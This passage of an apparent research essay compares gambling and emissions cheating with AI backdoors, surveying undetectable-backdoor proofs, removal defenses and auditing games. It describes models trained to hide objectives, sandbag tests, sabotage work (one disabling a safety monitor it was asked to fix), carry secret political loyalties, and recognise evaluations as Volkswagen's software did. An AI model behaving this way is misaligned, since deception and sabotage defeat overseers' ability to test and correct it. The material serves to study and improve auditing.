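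Tipton was caught because of his largest jackpot, a $16.5 million prize in Iowa. He bought the winning ticket in December 2010. GGB News' *Supreme court overturns rigging conviction* reports that lawyers for a trust based in Belize presented the ticket a year later, hours before the deadline, and would not say who had bought it. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay and asked for a criminal investigation. It made little progress until 2014, when investigators released a video of a man in a hooded jacket buying the ticket and people identified him as Tipton. Iowa's Supreme Court later ruled that the state had charged him too late over that jackpot, but by then he had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*.

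The authorities had missed an earlier chance to catch Tipton. According to the security company Sophos, investigators in Texas received a tip in 2006 that Tipton's brother had about $500,000 in consecutively marked bills. The brother said he had won the money in the Colorado lottery. The investigators didn't know that Tipton had written the program that drew Colorado's numbers.

### Volkswagen

US regulators used to certify diesel cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds and measuring the exhaust. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized this test. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software used clues including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can run for miles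 without anyone turning the steering wheel. When the clues matched a test, the pollution controls worked fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Tipton's code, like an ordinary backdoor, misbehaved only rarely, so a tester had to find one of the few evenings when it was active. Volkswagen's software recognized tests and let the cars break the rules nearly all the rest of the time, so almost any measurement it failed to recognize as a test would expose the fraud. An AI model that could tell an evaluation from real use could hide its behavior as Volkswagen's software did.

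Researchers at West Virginia University made such a measurement in 2013 by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed on the rollers. The researchers had not set out to find a fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. It admitted the truth only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

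According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, engineers suspected that the software for recognizing tests was leaving some cars in test mode on the road, and that this was damaging their hardware. The engineers started using the steering wheel's position to recognize tests more reliably, and the company told regulators that the update was an improvement.

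Regulators could have caught Volkswagen by testing on the road, or by changing the laboratory routine without notice. Reading the engine software might also have worked. In *How They Did It*, Moritz Contag and colleagues (2017) developed a tool to search such software for code that recognizes a test. They found potential examples in more than 400 of about 900 versions, but they already knew what kind of code to look for.

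### What the laboratories missed

As far as the records show, the cheats in all three gambling cases bypassed the testing laboratory. American Coin and Tipton replaced approved software, and Harris altered machines in the field. Apparently, none of them had to hide a trigger from someone reading the source code.

Defenders of certification can reasonably see this as a sign that laboratories are hard to fool. It could also mean that the cheats never needed to fool a laboratory because swapping a chip was easier.

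A dispute over near-misses offers some evidence of how thorough the reviewers were. Universal, a Japanese manufacturer, sold slot machines that first determined whether a player had lost, then often replaced the losing symbols with ones that looked like a narrow miss. Bourie writes that Nevada's regulators didn't know about this when they approved the machines and discovered it in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says* reports that the Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 against the feature, and Universal had to reprogram about 15,000 machines. Whether or not Universal meant to hide the feature, it was part of every losing game, which made it much easier to notice than a trigger that needed ten particular bets.

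Certification has missed accidental errors too. In 2009 a casino became suspicious of a man who kept winning large jackpots at Game King, a very popular and fully approved video poker machine. He had found a bug that neither the manufacturer nor the state's reviewers had caught.

### The frauds nobody counted

Suspicious winnings exposed Harris and Tipton, and outside researchers exposed Volkswagen. A tip led to another Nevada case, in which investigators suspected a software engineer of planting a flaw in 282 bingo consoles at 16 casinos. According to the Daily Racing Form, the flaw allegedly let the engineer play an almost unlimited number of cards in each game. American Coin is the only one of these cases that may have been uncovered mainly through routine inspection.

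The known frauds are unlikely to be typical. Tipton's associates had been collecting prizes since 2005, but he came under suspicion only after trying to cash a $16.5 million prize through a trust in Belize. Someone who claimed only modest prizes, through friends who seemed honest, might never have been caught.

Wisconsin's drawings show how a search based on winnings can miss tampering. Of the four affected drawings, only the one in 2007 led to a known theft. For the December 2010 drawing, Tipton gave Rhodes cards with several sets of numbers. Rhodes had second thoughts while buying the tickets and skipped some sets, including the one that won. Nobody would have had a reason to look at that drawing without the recovered machine.

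The search elsewhere was limited. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Jackpot fixing inquiry expands* (2015) reported that 37 states and territories used the association's generators, and that Iowa's investigators had asked members to review jackpots whose winners had chosen their own numbers. Colorado, Wisconsin and Oklahoma had confirmed paying suspect prizes totaling $8 million. *Backdooring the Lottery and Other Security Tales in Gaming*, by SeNet analysts Fritschie and Teitelman (2017), put Tipton's winnings at "$17 million (or perhaps more)".

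We can't estimate how many frauds there were from the number exposed unless we know how likely exposure was. If each fraud had a 50% chance of coming to light, three known cases would suggest about six in all. If the chance was 5%, they would suggest about 60. These cases don't provide a good estimate of that chance. It is also hard to measure how much fraud certification deters, because nobody can count the people who thought about rigging a machine and decided that the laboratory would catch them.

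### Were the frauds few, and did controls improve?

Defenders of certification reply that frauds have been rare and that regulators learned from each one. There is good evidence that crude chip-swapping has been rare in Nevada. Burbank writes that the American Coin affair led the Board to order tests of all 145,000 machines in the state for cheating devices. American Coin's 500 rigged machines were about 0.3% of these. If the tests had found another company cheating on this scale, the case would presumably be just as notorious, but in 1997 Bourie still called American Coin the biggest cheating scandal in the history of Nevada gambling. However, a test that compares chips with approved versions can't find anything hidden in the approved versions, and it wouldn't have stopped Harris from predicting keno.

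Nevada amended its rules in 1989 to forbid the near-miss method, and its machines must now verify their own software when they start up. But inspection did not keep pace with the number of machines. By 1996 the state had 185,610 of them, and Bourie calculated that its field staff would need more than five years, working every day, to check them all.

Random samples make up for this in some cases. A New Jersey official told Bourie that the state inspected every machine when a casino installed it, and later rechecked a sample at "a 95% assurance level with a 2% deviation". If that means a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects 2% of machines, a sample of about 150 is enough. Such a sample works well against a company that rigs hundreds of machines. If an insider had altered only ten of New Jersey's 33,000 machines, the sample would have less than a 5% chance of including one.

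Car regulators also tightened their controls. Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it would also test cars under ordinary driving conditions, and the European Union began requiring road tests in 2017. They could have acted much earlier. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled US charges that their software cut pollution during the official test and let it rise on the highway. American regulators responded by developing road tests for trucks, but they continued to certify cars on rollers.

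## How far the proofs apply to real models

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proofs apply to models with a single layer of random numbers that training never changes. A modern language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts almost all of their weights. A fair objection to the impossibility view is that the white-box proofs don't cover any system an AI auditor is likely to examine.

As of December 2026, nobody has proved that a developer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a frontier language model trained in the usual way. The black-box theorem, however, covers any model whose input has room for a signature. It therefore still limits a tester who can only send prompts to a frontier model, although hiding a signature in natural-looking text takes extra work.

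The white-box proofs are hard to extend to real models because "undetectable" means indistinguishable from what honest training would have produced. A mathematician can write down exactly what honest training produces for a layer of random draws, but nobody can do that for the weights of a trained language model. Researchers have tried several ways around this since 2022, and each has drawbacks.

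### Models that are obfuscated anyway

One way is to change what counts as honest. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no feasible algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that are the same size and compute the same thing.

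They prove that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in such a network that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They also extend the method to language models, where it needs changes because an attacker can't alter a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel.

The proof that relies on obfuscation covers networks of any depth in principle, but it requires the honest model to be obfuscated too. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that such honest models are contrived and that the obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. A developer who submitted an obfuscated model would have to explain why, and a regulator could easily deal with the problem by refusing to certify such models.

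Draguns and colleagues (2024) describe another construction, which builds cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Even a tester with access to the weights can't feasibly trigger the backdoor. But according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the backdoor isn't fully undetectable to a tester with that access. The tester might therefore establish that the model contains something hidden without finding out what it does, which should be enough to withhold approval.

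### Pre-trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 deal with image classifiers that people use in practice, including ResNet-18, a network of moderate size, and Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer design to images.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with an honestly trained classifier. The attacker alters some of the weights in its final layers and adds random noise to hide the changes. The classifier then assigns images carrying the trigger to a category the attacker chose. The researchers prove that telling the backdoored classifier from a clean one is at least as hard as sparse principal component analysis, the problem behind the 2022 ReLU construction.

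The attack was tested on three network designs and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it succeeded 93.5% of the time with ResNet-18 and more than 99% with the other two designs. Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all nine combinations of design and dataset.

One weakness of the proof is that its clean baseline is the original classifier with the same kind of random noise added, rather than the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues defend this by showing that the noise leaves every answer unchanged if the classifier isn't too close to undecided on the images, so the noisy version is as clean as the original. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce weights with this noise added.

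The objection matters to a tester because the proof doesn't rule out a test that detects the noise itself. A regulator could treat unexplained noise in the weights as suspicious, as a slot machine laboratory might treat a block of meaningless data. The backdoored classifiers were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and a buyer who knew the original's accuracy would notice the larger drops.

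Eggen and colleagues insert a backdoor without adding noise. A network that can tell cats from dogs must already represent the difference between them internally, and their attack strengthens such a difference so that a trigger can push an image from one category into another. They tried five defenses, including pruning little-used neurons and searching for the trigger, and none removed the backdoor without making the classifier useless.

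The claim that the backdoor is undetectable is only a conjecture. A tester would have to distinguish two distributions of weights, honest and tampered, without knowing either one. That sounds hard, and the backdoor survived five defenses, but another defense might still work.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't reveal

The strongest guarantee so far comes from Bogdanov and colleagues. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even a tester with unlimited computing power and every weight can do little better than guess. It works in networks with many layers, provided that they meet three conditions:

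1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random bell-curve numbers, and produces far fewer numbers than it receives. Training leaves this layer alone.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. If two sets of numbers entering these layers are far apart, the outputs must be fairly far apart too, and if they are close, the outputs must be close. Training can otherwise change these layers freely.
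3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

Each condition has legitimate uses. Engineers compress data with random matrices because these matrices roughly preserve the distances between inputs. To make a network more robust, some engineers limit how much it can stretch distances.

The backdoor is a secret pattern z, with a +1 or −1 for each entry of the input. The trainer makes the first layer cancel z almost completely. Adding z to any input x then barely changes the first layer's output, and the second condition ensures that the final output barely changes either.

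A dishonest trainer can hide a pattern so well because honest random matrices also nearly cancel some patterns. With 10,000 entries there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and by chance a matrix will nearly cancel a few of them. Nobody knows how to find them. The dishonest trainer's matrix looks like any other, but the trainer knows one of the patterns it nearly cancels.

This backdoor makes a network give similar outputs for very different inputs, whereas the earlier backdoors made it give different answers to similar inputs. Suppose an archive checks a scanned document for alterations by comparing a network's outputs for the scan and the original. The keyholder could change every pixel according to z and the document would still pass. But the keyholder couldn't use this backdoor to choose the network's answer, for example to get a loan approved or make a language model write flawed code. Bogdanov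 and colleagues leave open whether stronger kinds of control are possible.

### How close is close?

They measure undetectability by total variation distance. If P is the distribution of honest models and Q the distribution of backdoored ones, then

distance(P, Q) = the largest value of | P(A) − Q(A) |

where A can be any set of models that a tester might decide to flag. This is the tester's advantage again, but for the best conceivable tester instead of the best feasible one. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means that somebody could always tell them apart. At a distance of 0.1, a tester who faces honest and backdoored models equally often can be right at most 55% of the time.

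If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. It shrinks as n grows relative to m, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that achieves an advantage of about this size.

The test adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, an honest model's total averages 1,000,000 and typically varies by about 1,400 by chance. A backdoored model's total averages about 100 less, because the matrix has almost no extent in the direction of z. The tester therefore learns practically nothing from one model. But a regulator who collected about 800 models from the same trainer, each with its own backdoor, could combine the totals and see a shortfall of about two standard deviations. A trainer who planted only a few backdoors would be safe from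 this test.

### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor isn't much of a threat if outsiders can do the same thing without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio:

strength = (smallest output distance an outsider can feasibly achieve) / (largest output distance the keyholder gets)

The outsider has all the weights and may use any two different inputs. The keyholder has to use x and x + z, and the ratio uses the x that is worst for the keyholder. If the strength is above 1, the key lets its holder do something that nobody else can.

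In their worked setting, m is the square root of n and the number of layers is the fourth root of n. With n = 10,000, that gives m = 100 and ten layers. Let each activation multiply negative numbers by 1/100, a common default, and let each later layer stretch some directions up to twice as much as others. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed strength is then

(1/100)¹⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰ / (100 × 100 × 2⁹) ≈ 2,500

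The factor 2¹⁰⁰ comes from n/m and gives the keyholder their power. The other factors allow for distortion in the later layers and for what an outsider might be able to do.

The result is sensitive to these choices. At this input size, the theorem allows layers to stretch some directions up to about 79 times as much as others, but at that limit the formula gives a number far below 1, which guarantees nothing. For inputs with 100 million entries, roughly the size of a 36-megapixel color photograph, the number is extremely large even at the greatest distortion the theorem allows.

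Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small version for pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs and 256 outputs in the first layer. A simple classifier using the network's outputs identified about 89% of the test images. The network's outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and its backdoored copy were much closer together than its outputs for that picture and one of a second ankle boot.

This shows that the mechanism works, but not that the backdoor is hidden at that size. With only about three inputs per output, the theorem guarantees a backdoor strength of less than 1, and the researchers did not estimate the total variation distance. They suspect that a stronger backdoor than the theorem allows would still be infeasible to detect, though no longer impossible, but they leave the question open.

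They applied the same measure to the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor and found that its strength is less than 1. Someone with the weights but no key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the key's. The same must be true of honestly trained models of that kind, since otherwise this method would detect the backdoor. The 2022 proof of undetectability still stands, but the key gives the dishonest trainer an advantage only if the bank keeps the weights secret from everyone else.

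### Which results cover which models

| Result | Model class | Tester's access | Assumption | Undetectability | What the backdoor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), signatures | Any model whose input has room for a signature | Black-box | One-way functions exist | Computational, proved | Gives the keyholder's chosen answer |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), Fourier features | One layer of random cosine features | White-box | Lattice problems are hard | Computational, proved | Reverses the answer after a small change |
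| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), ReLU | One layer of random ReLU neurons | White-box | Planted cliques are hard to find | Computational, proof sketched | Turns −1 into +1 |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest developers obfuscate it too | White-box | Obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Computational, proved | Gives the keyholder's chosen answer |
| Draguns and colleagues (2024) | Transformer language models with cryptographic parts added | White-box | Standard cryptography | Not fully undetectable, but infeasible to trigger | Produces a planted behavior |
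| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | White-box | Sparse principal component analysis is hard | Computational, proved against a noisy reference | Sends images to a chosen category |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet and Vision Transformer image classifiers | White-box | The hypothesis test is intractable | Conjectured | Moves images from one category to another |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | White-box | None for hiding; hard lattice problems for keeping others out | Statistical, proved | Makes distant inputs give similar outputs |

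A frontier language model meets the third of Bogdanov and colleagues' conditions, because text is discrete, but it fails the others. Training adjusts its first layer, and most such models contain normalization steps that discard the length of their input vector, so some very different internal states become identical. The other white-box proofs don't cover frontier models either.

This is a limit of the proofs, and it doesn't mean language models are safe. Nobody has a method for certifying that a frontier model is free of backdoors. Testers also have the same problem as the mathematicians, because it is hard to say that a set of weights looks wrong without a description of what honest weights look like.

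### What would happen if the assumptions failed

The undetectability that Bogdanov and colleagues prove does not assume that any problem is hard to solve. If somebody found a fast algorithm for every lattice problem, or even proved that P equals NP with a practical method, the backdoored models would still look like honest ones. Outsiders could then find patterns like z themselves, but finding one wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it, since honest matrices contain such patterns too.

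Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices doesn't undermine the proof by Bogdanov and colleagues, which, like the 2022 Fourier-feature proof, assumes only that problems on general lattices are hard. If someone extended the attack to all lattices at the same speed, about n^(log n) steps, the main theorem would still formally hold, since it assumes only that no algorithm is as fast as a fixed power of n, but it would lose its practical value because n^(log n) is manageable for moderate n. A variant in which the first layer produces a single number makes the stronger assumption that lattice problems take nearly exponential time, which the extended attack would disprove.

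The obfuscation result is more vulnerable to quantum computers. The best-founded constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation use bilinear maps, a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography that a large quantum computer could break.

The attack by Choudhary and colleagues relies on an assumption that follows from the planted clique conjecture, not on lattices. The guarantee is only that a tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, at an unspecified rate. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs and the secret signal involves 22 of them. There are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose those 22, which is too many to try, but the theorem doesn't rule out a faster method that works at this size.

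### Backdoors planted through training data

All the constructions above need someone who controls the random draws or the weights. A compromised data supplier has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such a supplier can't get the protection that digital signatures give a dishonest trainer, as long as the secret rule for the trigger reaches the model only through the training labels.

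If an attacker can train a model to recognize a trigger from labeled examples, an investigator with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule for the trigger too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of rule with a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and investigator's success rose together as the number of examples increased. When the rule was a cryptographic problem related to Learning With Errors, neither did better than chance.

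An investigator who has already seen a poisoned model's backdoor triggered might be able to work out the whole rule from a thousand triggers, which the doctored loan applications in the signature-based scheme would not allow.

The result is less help to a tester who has found nothing, because it assumes that the investigator already has representative examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply them. Reconstructing a rule is also a different task from noticing that one exists. If the attacker poisoned the data used for a frontier model's main training run, repeating that run would be very expensive, though a smaller experiment might be enough.

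A dishonest developer isn't bound by these limits, because it can edit the weights directly. A model with a trustworthy developer but training data from strangers is open to a narrower range of attacks, so auditors have a reason to find out who could have changed the weights and who could have changed only the data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reply to the impossibility view. If a user can neutralize any backdoor that might be present, it doesn't matter whether a tester can detect one. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first inspecting them for germs.

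A common defense is to make many small random changes to an input and combine the model's answers. This works quite well against accidental weak spots, which tend to be small, but not against deliberate ones, because whoever plants them can corrupt the answers for every input close to a chosen one without noticeably reducing the model's average accuracy.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues query the model far away from the suspicious input instead. Suppose the bank's model gives each application a risk score, and the true score is close to a linear function, a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. To score an application x*, the bank would do the following:

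1. Pick a random application x.
2. Draw a straight line from x* through x, and pick a second point x′ on it. The method for choosing x′ ensures that, taken alone, it is also a perfectly random application.
3. Ask the model to score x and x′, but not x* itself.
4. Extend the line through those two scores back to x*, and read off the score there.
5. Repeat this with new random points, and take the median of the results.

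An accurate model scores most random applications accurately, so most repetitions use two accurate scores. A dishonest applicant who chooses x* still can't control which points the bank asks about. The method works without the bank ever learning whether x* contained a trigger.

The method works without access to the weights or any training data. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many entries an application has, whereas learning a linear model from scratch takes at least about as many examples as there are entries.

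The method magnifies errors in the model's scores. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all random points lie close to the outer edge, so x and x′ tend to be near each other and far from x*. If they are 98% and 99% of the way from x* to the edge, an error of 0.01 in one score changes the result at x* by about 1. In general, this magnification grows in proportion to the number of entries, n. To guarantee a score within 1 point for applications with 100 entries, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within 0.0005 on most of them.

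If the noise in the true scores is random and harmless, an improved version reduces the growth from n to about n^0.9 and stops an attacker from shifting the average result. This version uses some fresh, correctly labeled data to estimate and subtract any bias the attacker introduced.

The method still works for curved relationships if the true scores follow a polynomial, but it needs a few more points on each line and a much more accurate supplied model. For a polynomial of degree 3 with 100 entries, the proof requires the supplied model to be about 10¹⁵ times more accurate than the final answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some growth in the required accuracy is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

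### Cleaning a whole model

Another method produces an entire clean model. It works when the inputs are made of yes-or-no entries and the true answers combine a few strong patterns, each depending on whether the number of "no" entries in some group is odd or even. Shallow decision trees meet the second condition.

The user queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measures each one's strength on fresh data from a trusted source. An accurate model can't omit a real strong pattern or include a false strong one, so the final model is practically independent of who supplied the original, again as measured by total variation distance.

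The cleaning method can also take far fewer steps than learning the function from random examples. If the answer depends on only about log n of the n entries, the best general methods known for learning it take around n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰ for 1,000 entries, while the cleaning method's step count grows only as a fixed power of n. But for functions like these, the proof holds only if the suspect model is wrong on no more than one input in 36 million.

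These methods require the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a random sample. They also require the true answers to have the right mathematical form and the inputs to be evenly spread over a known range, which the user generally has to assume.

Every method needs a condition of the second kind. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the true answers have no structure, questioning the suspect model is no better than collecting about the same amount of fresh data, so the user might as well train a new model. That rules the approach out for frontier language models today. Nobody knows a simple formula for a good answer to a prompt, and people usually buy access to such a model because they can't afford to train one.

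### When defense is possible at all

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study the limits of any defense. An attacker picks a function and secretly changes it so that it gives a different answer on a trigger. The trigger is chosen at random, so the attacker can't pick one that exploits a blind spot. The defender has the complete model but no correctly labeled data, and must decide whether to trust the model's answer on a particular input.

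If both sides have unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits, defense is strictly easier than learning, because a feasible defender can defend some functions that no feasible algorithm can learn from examples.

Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, no feasible defense works for every function in a class rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks form such a class because they can imitate any program of moderate size, including obfuscated ones. A defense could still work for the networks that ordinary training produces, since those are a small part of everything a network could compute. But to rely on it, a regulator would need some assurance that the network came from ordinary training.

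## How often auditors find planted behavior in language models

Nobody has proved that a developer can hide a behavior in an ordinary language model from a tester who reads its weights, so we need experiments to find out how well hiding works. Researchers usually run these as auditing games, in which one team plants a behavior in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

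There is good reason to expect auditors to do well. A developer who trains a model to misbehave in one narrow situation can't fully control what it does in similar situations, and an auditor needs to find only one of those where it also misbehaves. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors in several language models, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. An auditor could set off such a backdoor with a prompt that only comes close to the trigger, though this wouldn't work if the trigger were a digital signature.

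### Games that the auditors won

In the best-known auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, even by exploiting the reward models' mistakes (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They also trained it to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could study the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers.

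One successful method used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can label. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. These results are decent evidence that deeper access helps, but they come from four teams and one model. The game also included no honest models, so a team lost nothing by suspecting everything.

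In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent played the same auditing game and found the planted behavior 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%, though this may be an overestimate because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agent. Its successes depended on interpretability tools and on searching the training data. A second agent had an easier task. The researchers described a behavior to it, and it built a test for that behavior. 88% of its tests correctly separated models with the behavior from models without it.

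Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence for the saboteurs.

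The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence got lost when the agent averaged over thousands of conversations, many of them slightly odd for other reasons. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

This is the strongest result in the auditors' favor, and it involved the kind of model that companies sell. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One of them, when asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, changed it so that it no longer detected anything. Running many conversations works well against behavior that is merely uncommon. A set of 2,000 conversations will contain about 20 examples if a model misbehaves in 1% of them, but probably none if the behavior needs a secret phrase. An external tester might have struggled more than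 Anthropic did, because the sabotage appeared mainly in tasks that resembled Anthropic's internal work.

### A benchmark of auditing tools

Sheshadri and colleagues measured success over a larger set of models, which they made by planting 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviors included flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

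| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes many texts for the suspect model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A second model that sets up many conversations in which the suspect model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes many openings for the suspect model's own answers | 51.6% |
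| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| White-box steering of the suspect model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. When the model that praised Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The agent found the behavior this way in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while ordinary chat had rarely found it. The concealment failed here because the model had learned to produce the kind of conversation it was trained on, and no one had trained it not to.

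White-box tools helped in some cases. One model expressed skepticism about regulating AI when users brought up specific laws. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. But on the models with stronger training against confessing, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average. They produced a lot of noise, and the agent wasted time on it. Steering models toward honesty even led them to admit to faults they didn't have.

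How the researchers planted the behavior affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. Agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in that group. A dishonest developer would presumably try to make the behavior at least that hard to find.

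The scoring was generous. The agent knew that every model was hiding something, and a list of ten accusations, most of them false, would not help a regulator much. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A current model would probably make a better auditor, although a dishonest developer could also use one to conceal behavior.

### False accusations in the sandbagging game

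An auditor can also wrongly accuse an honest developer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) designed a game that penalized this mistake. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example so that a regulator underestimates how good a model is at hacking.

A team of three or four auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. They had the models' weights, a weaker model they knew was honest, and 160 person-hours. They judged one of the five correctly. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging and cleared one of the sandbaggers, Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

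One of the honest models was a copy of the trusted weaker model, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors expected a model of that size to do better, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. They may have exaggerated their confidence because the rules rewarded confident answers, but the result is still awkward because they had the trusted model for comparison.

Black-box methods did worst. Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate a genuinely weaker model, so its deliberate errors looked unintentional. The harmless models behaved oddly, for example by switching languages mid-reasoning, and the auditors mistook this for a sign of concealment. The auditors also tested whether different prompts would sharply raise a model's scores, but some harmless models improved more than Cedar.

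The auditors' white-box methods included probes, which are simple formulas that score a model's internal activity for some property, in this case dishonesty. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests, so the auditors would have reached somewhat better verdicts if they had relied on the probes. They didn't trust the probes enough to do so, and their caution was reasonable, because the probes also reacted to a habit of using double negatives that the other team had planted as a distraction.

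Training the models worked best. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours, the auditors could fine-tune each model on a correct answer to one test question and see how much its score on the whole test improved. Cedar's performance recovered fully. The researchers later confirmed that the other sandbagger's would have too, but the auditors ran out of time before trying it on the relevant test. Fine-tuning also raised one honest model's score on a difficult science test by ten points, so the auditors continued to suspect it. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five, while random guessing would average two and a half.

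Tests by one team on a handful of models are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. But in an earlier practice game, where the other team made only a token effort to hide anything, the auditors caught one of the two models that were deliberately underperforming and had no false positives. The contrast suggests that detection depends a good deal on how hard the developer tries to conceal the behavior.

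A regulator who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need to prove sandbagging. If training on one worked example restores the hidden performance, the regulator can measure that. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term measure, but warn that performance may be easier to restore in models made to sandbag for an experiment than in real sandbaggers.

### Secret loyalties

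A secret loyalty is harder to detect because it doesn't produce a suspiciously low test score. Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to act on them whenever this would help a particular politician. In held-out conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes.

The planted behavior seldom appeared outside the intended conversations. The training data included many near misses, such as conversations about a different politician, in which the model refused to help. The model trained on these examples showed the behavior for the wrong politician in at most 1 of 100 conversations, compared with 19 of 100 for a version trained without them. Auditors' chances of finding such leaks therefore depend partly on how much effort the developer puts into preventing them.

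Lamerton and Roger's black-box techniques failed when the auditor didn't know which politician the model was loyal to, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model at each level of knowledge, so a technique with a true success rate of several percent could still have scored zero, but every score without the politician's name was zero. When the auditor knew the politician, success rates on the three main models ranged from 0 to 17%.

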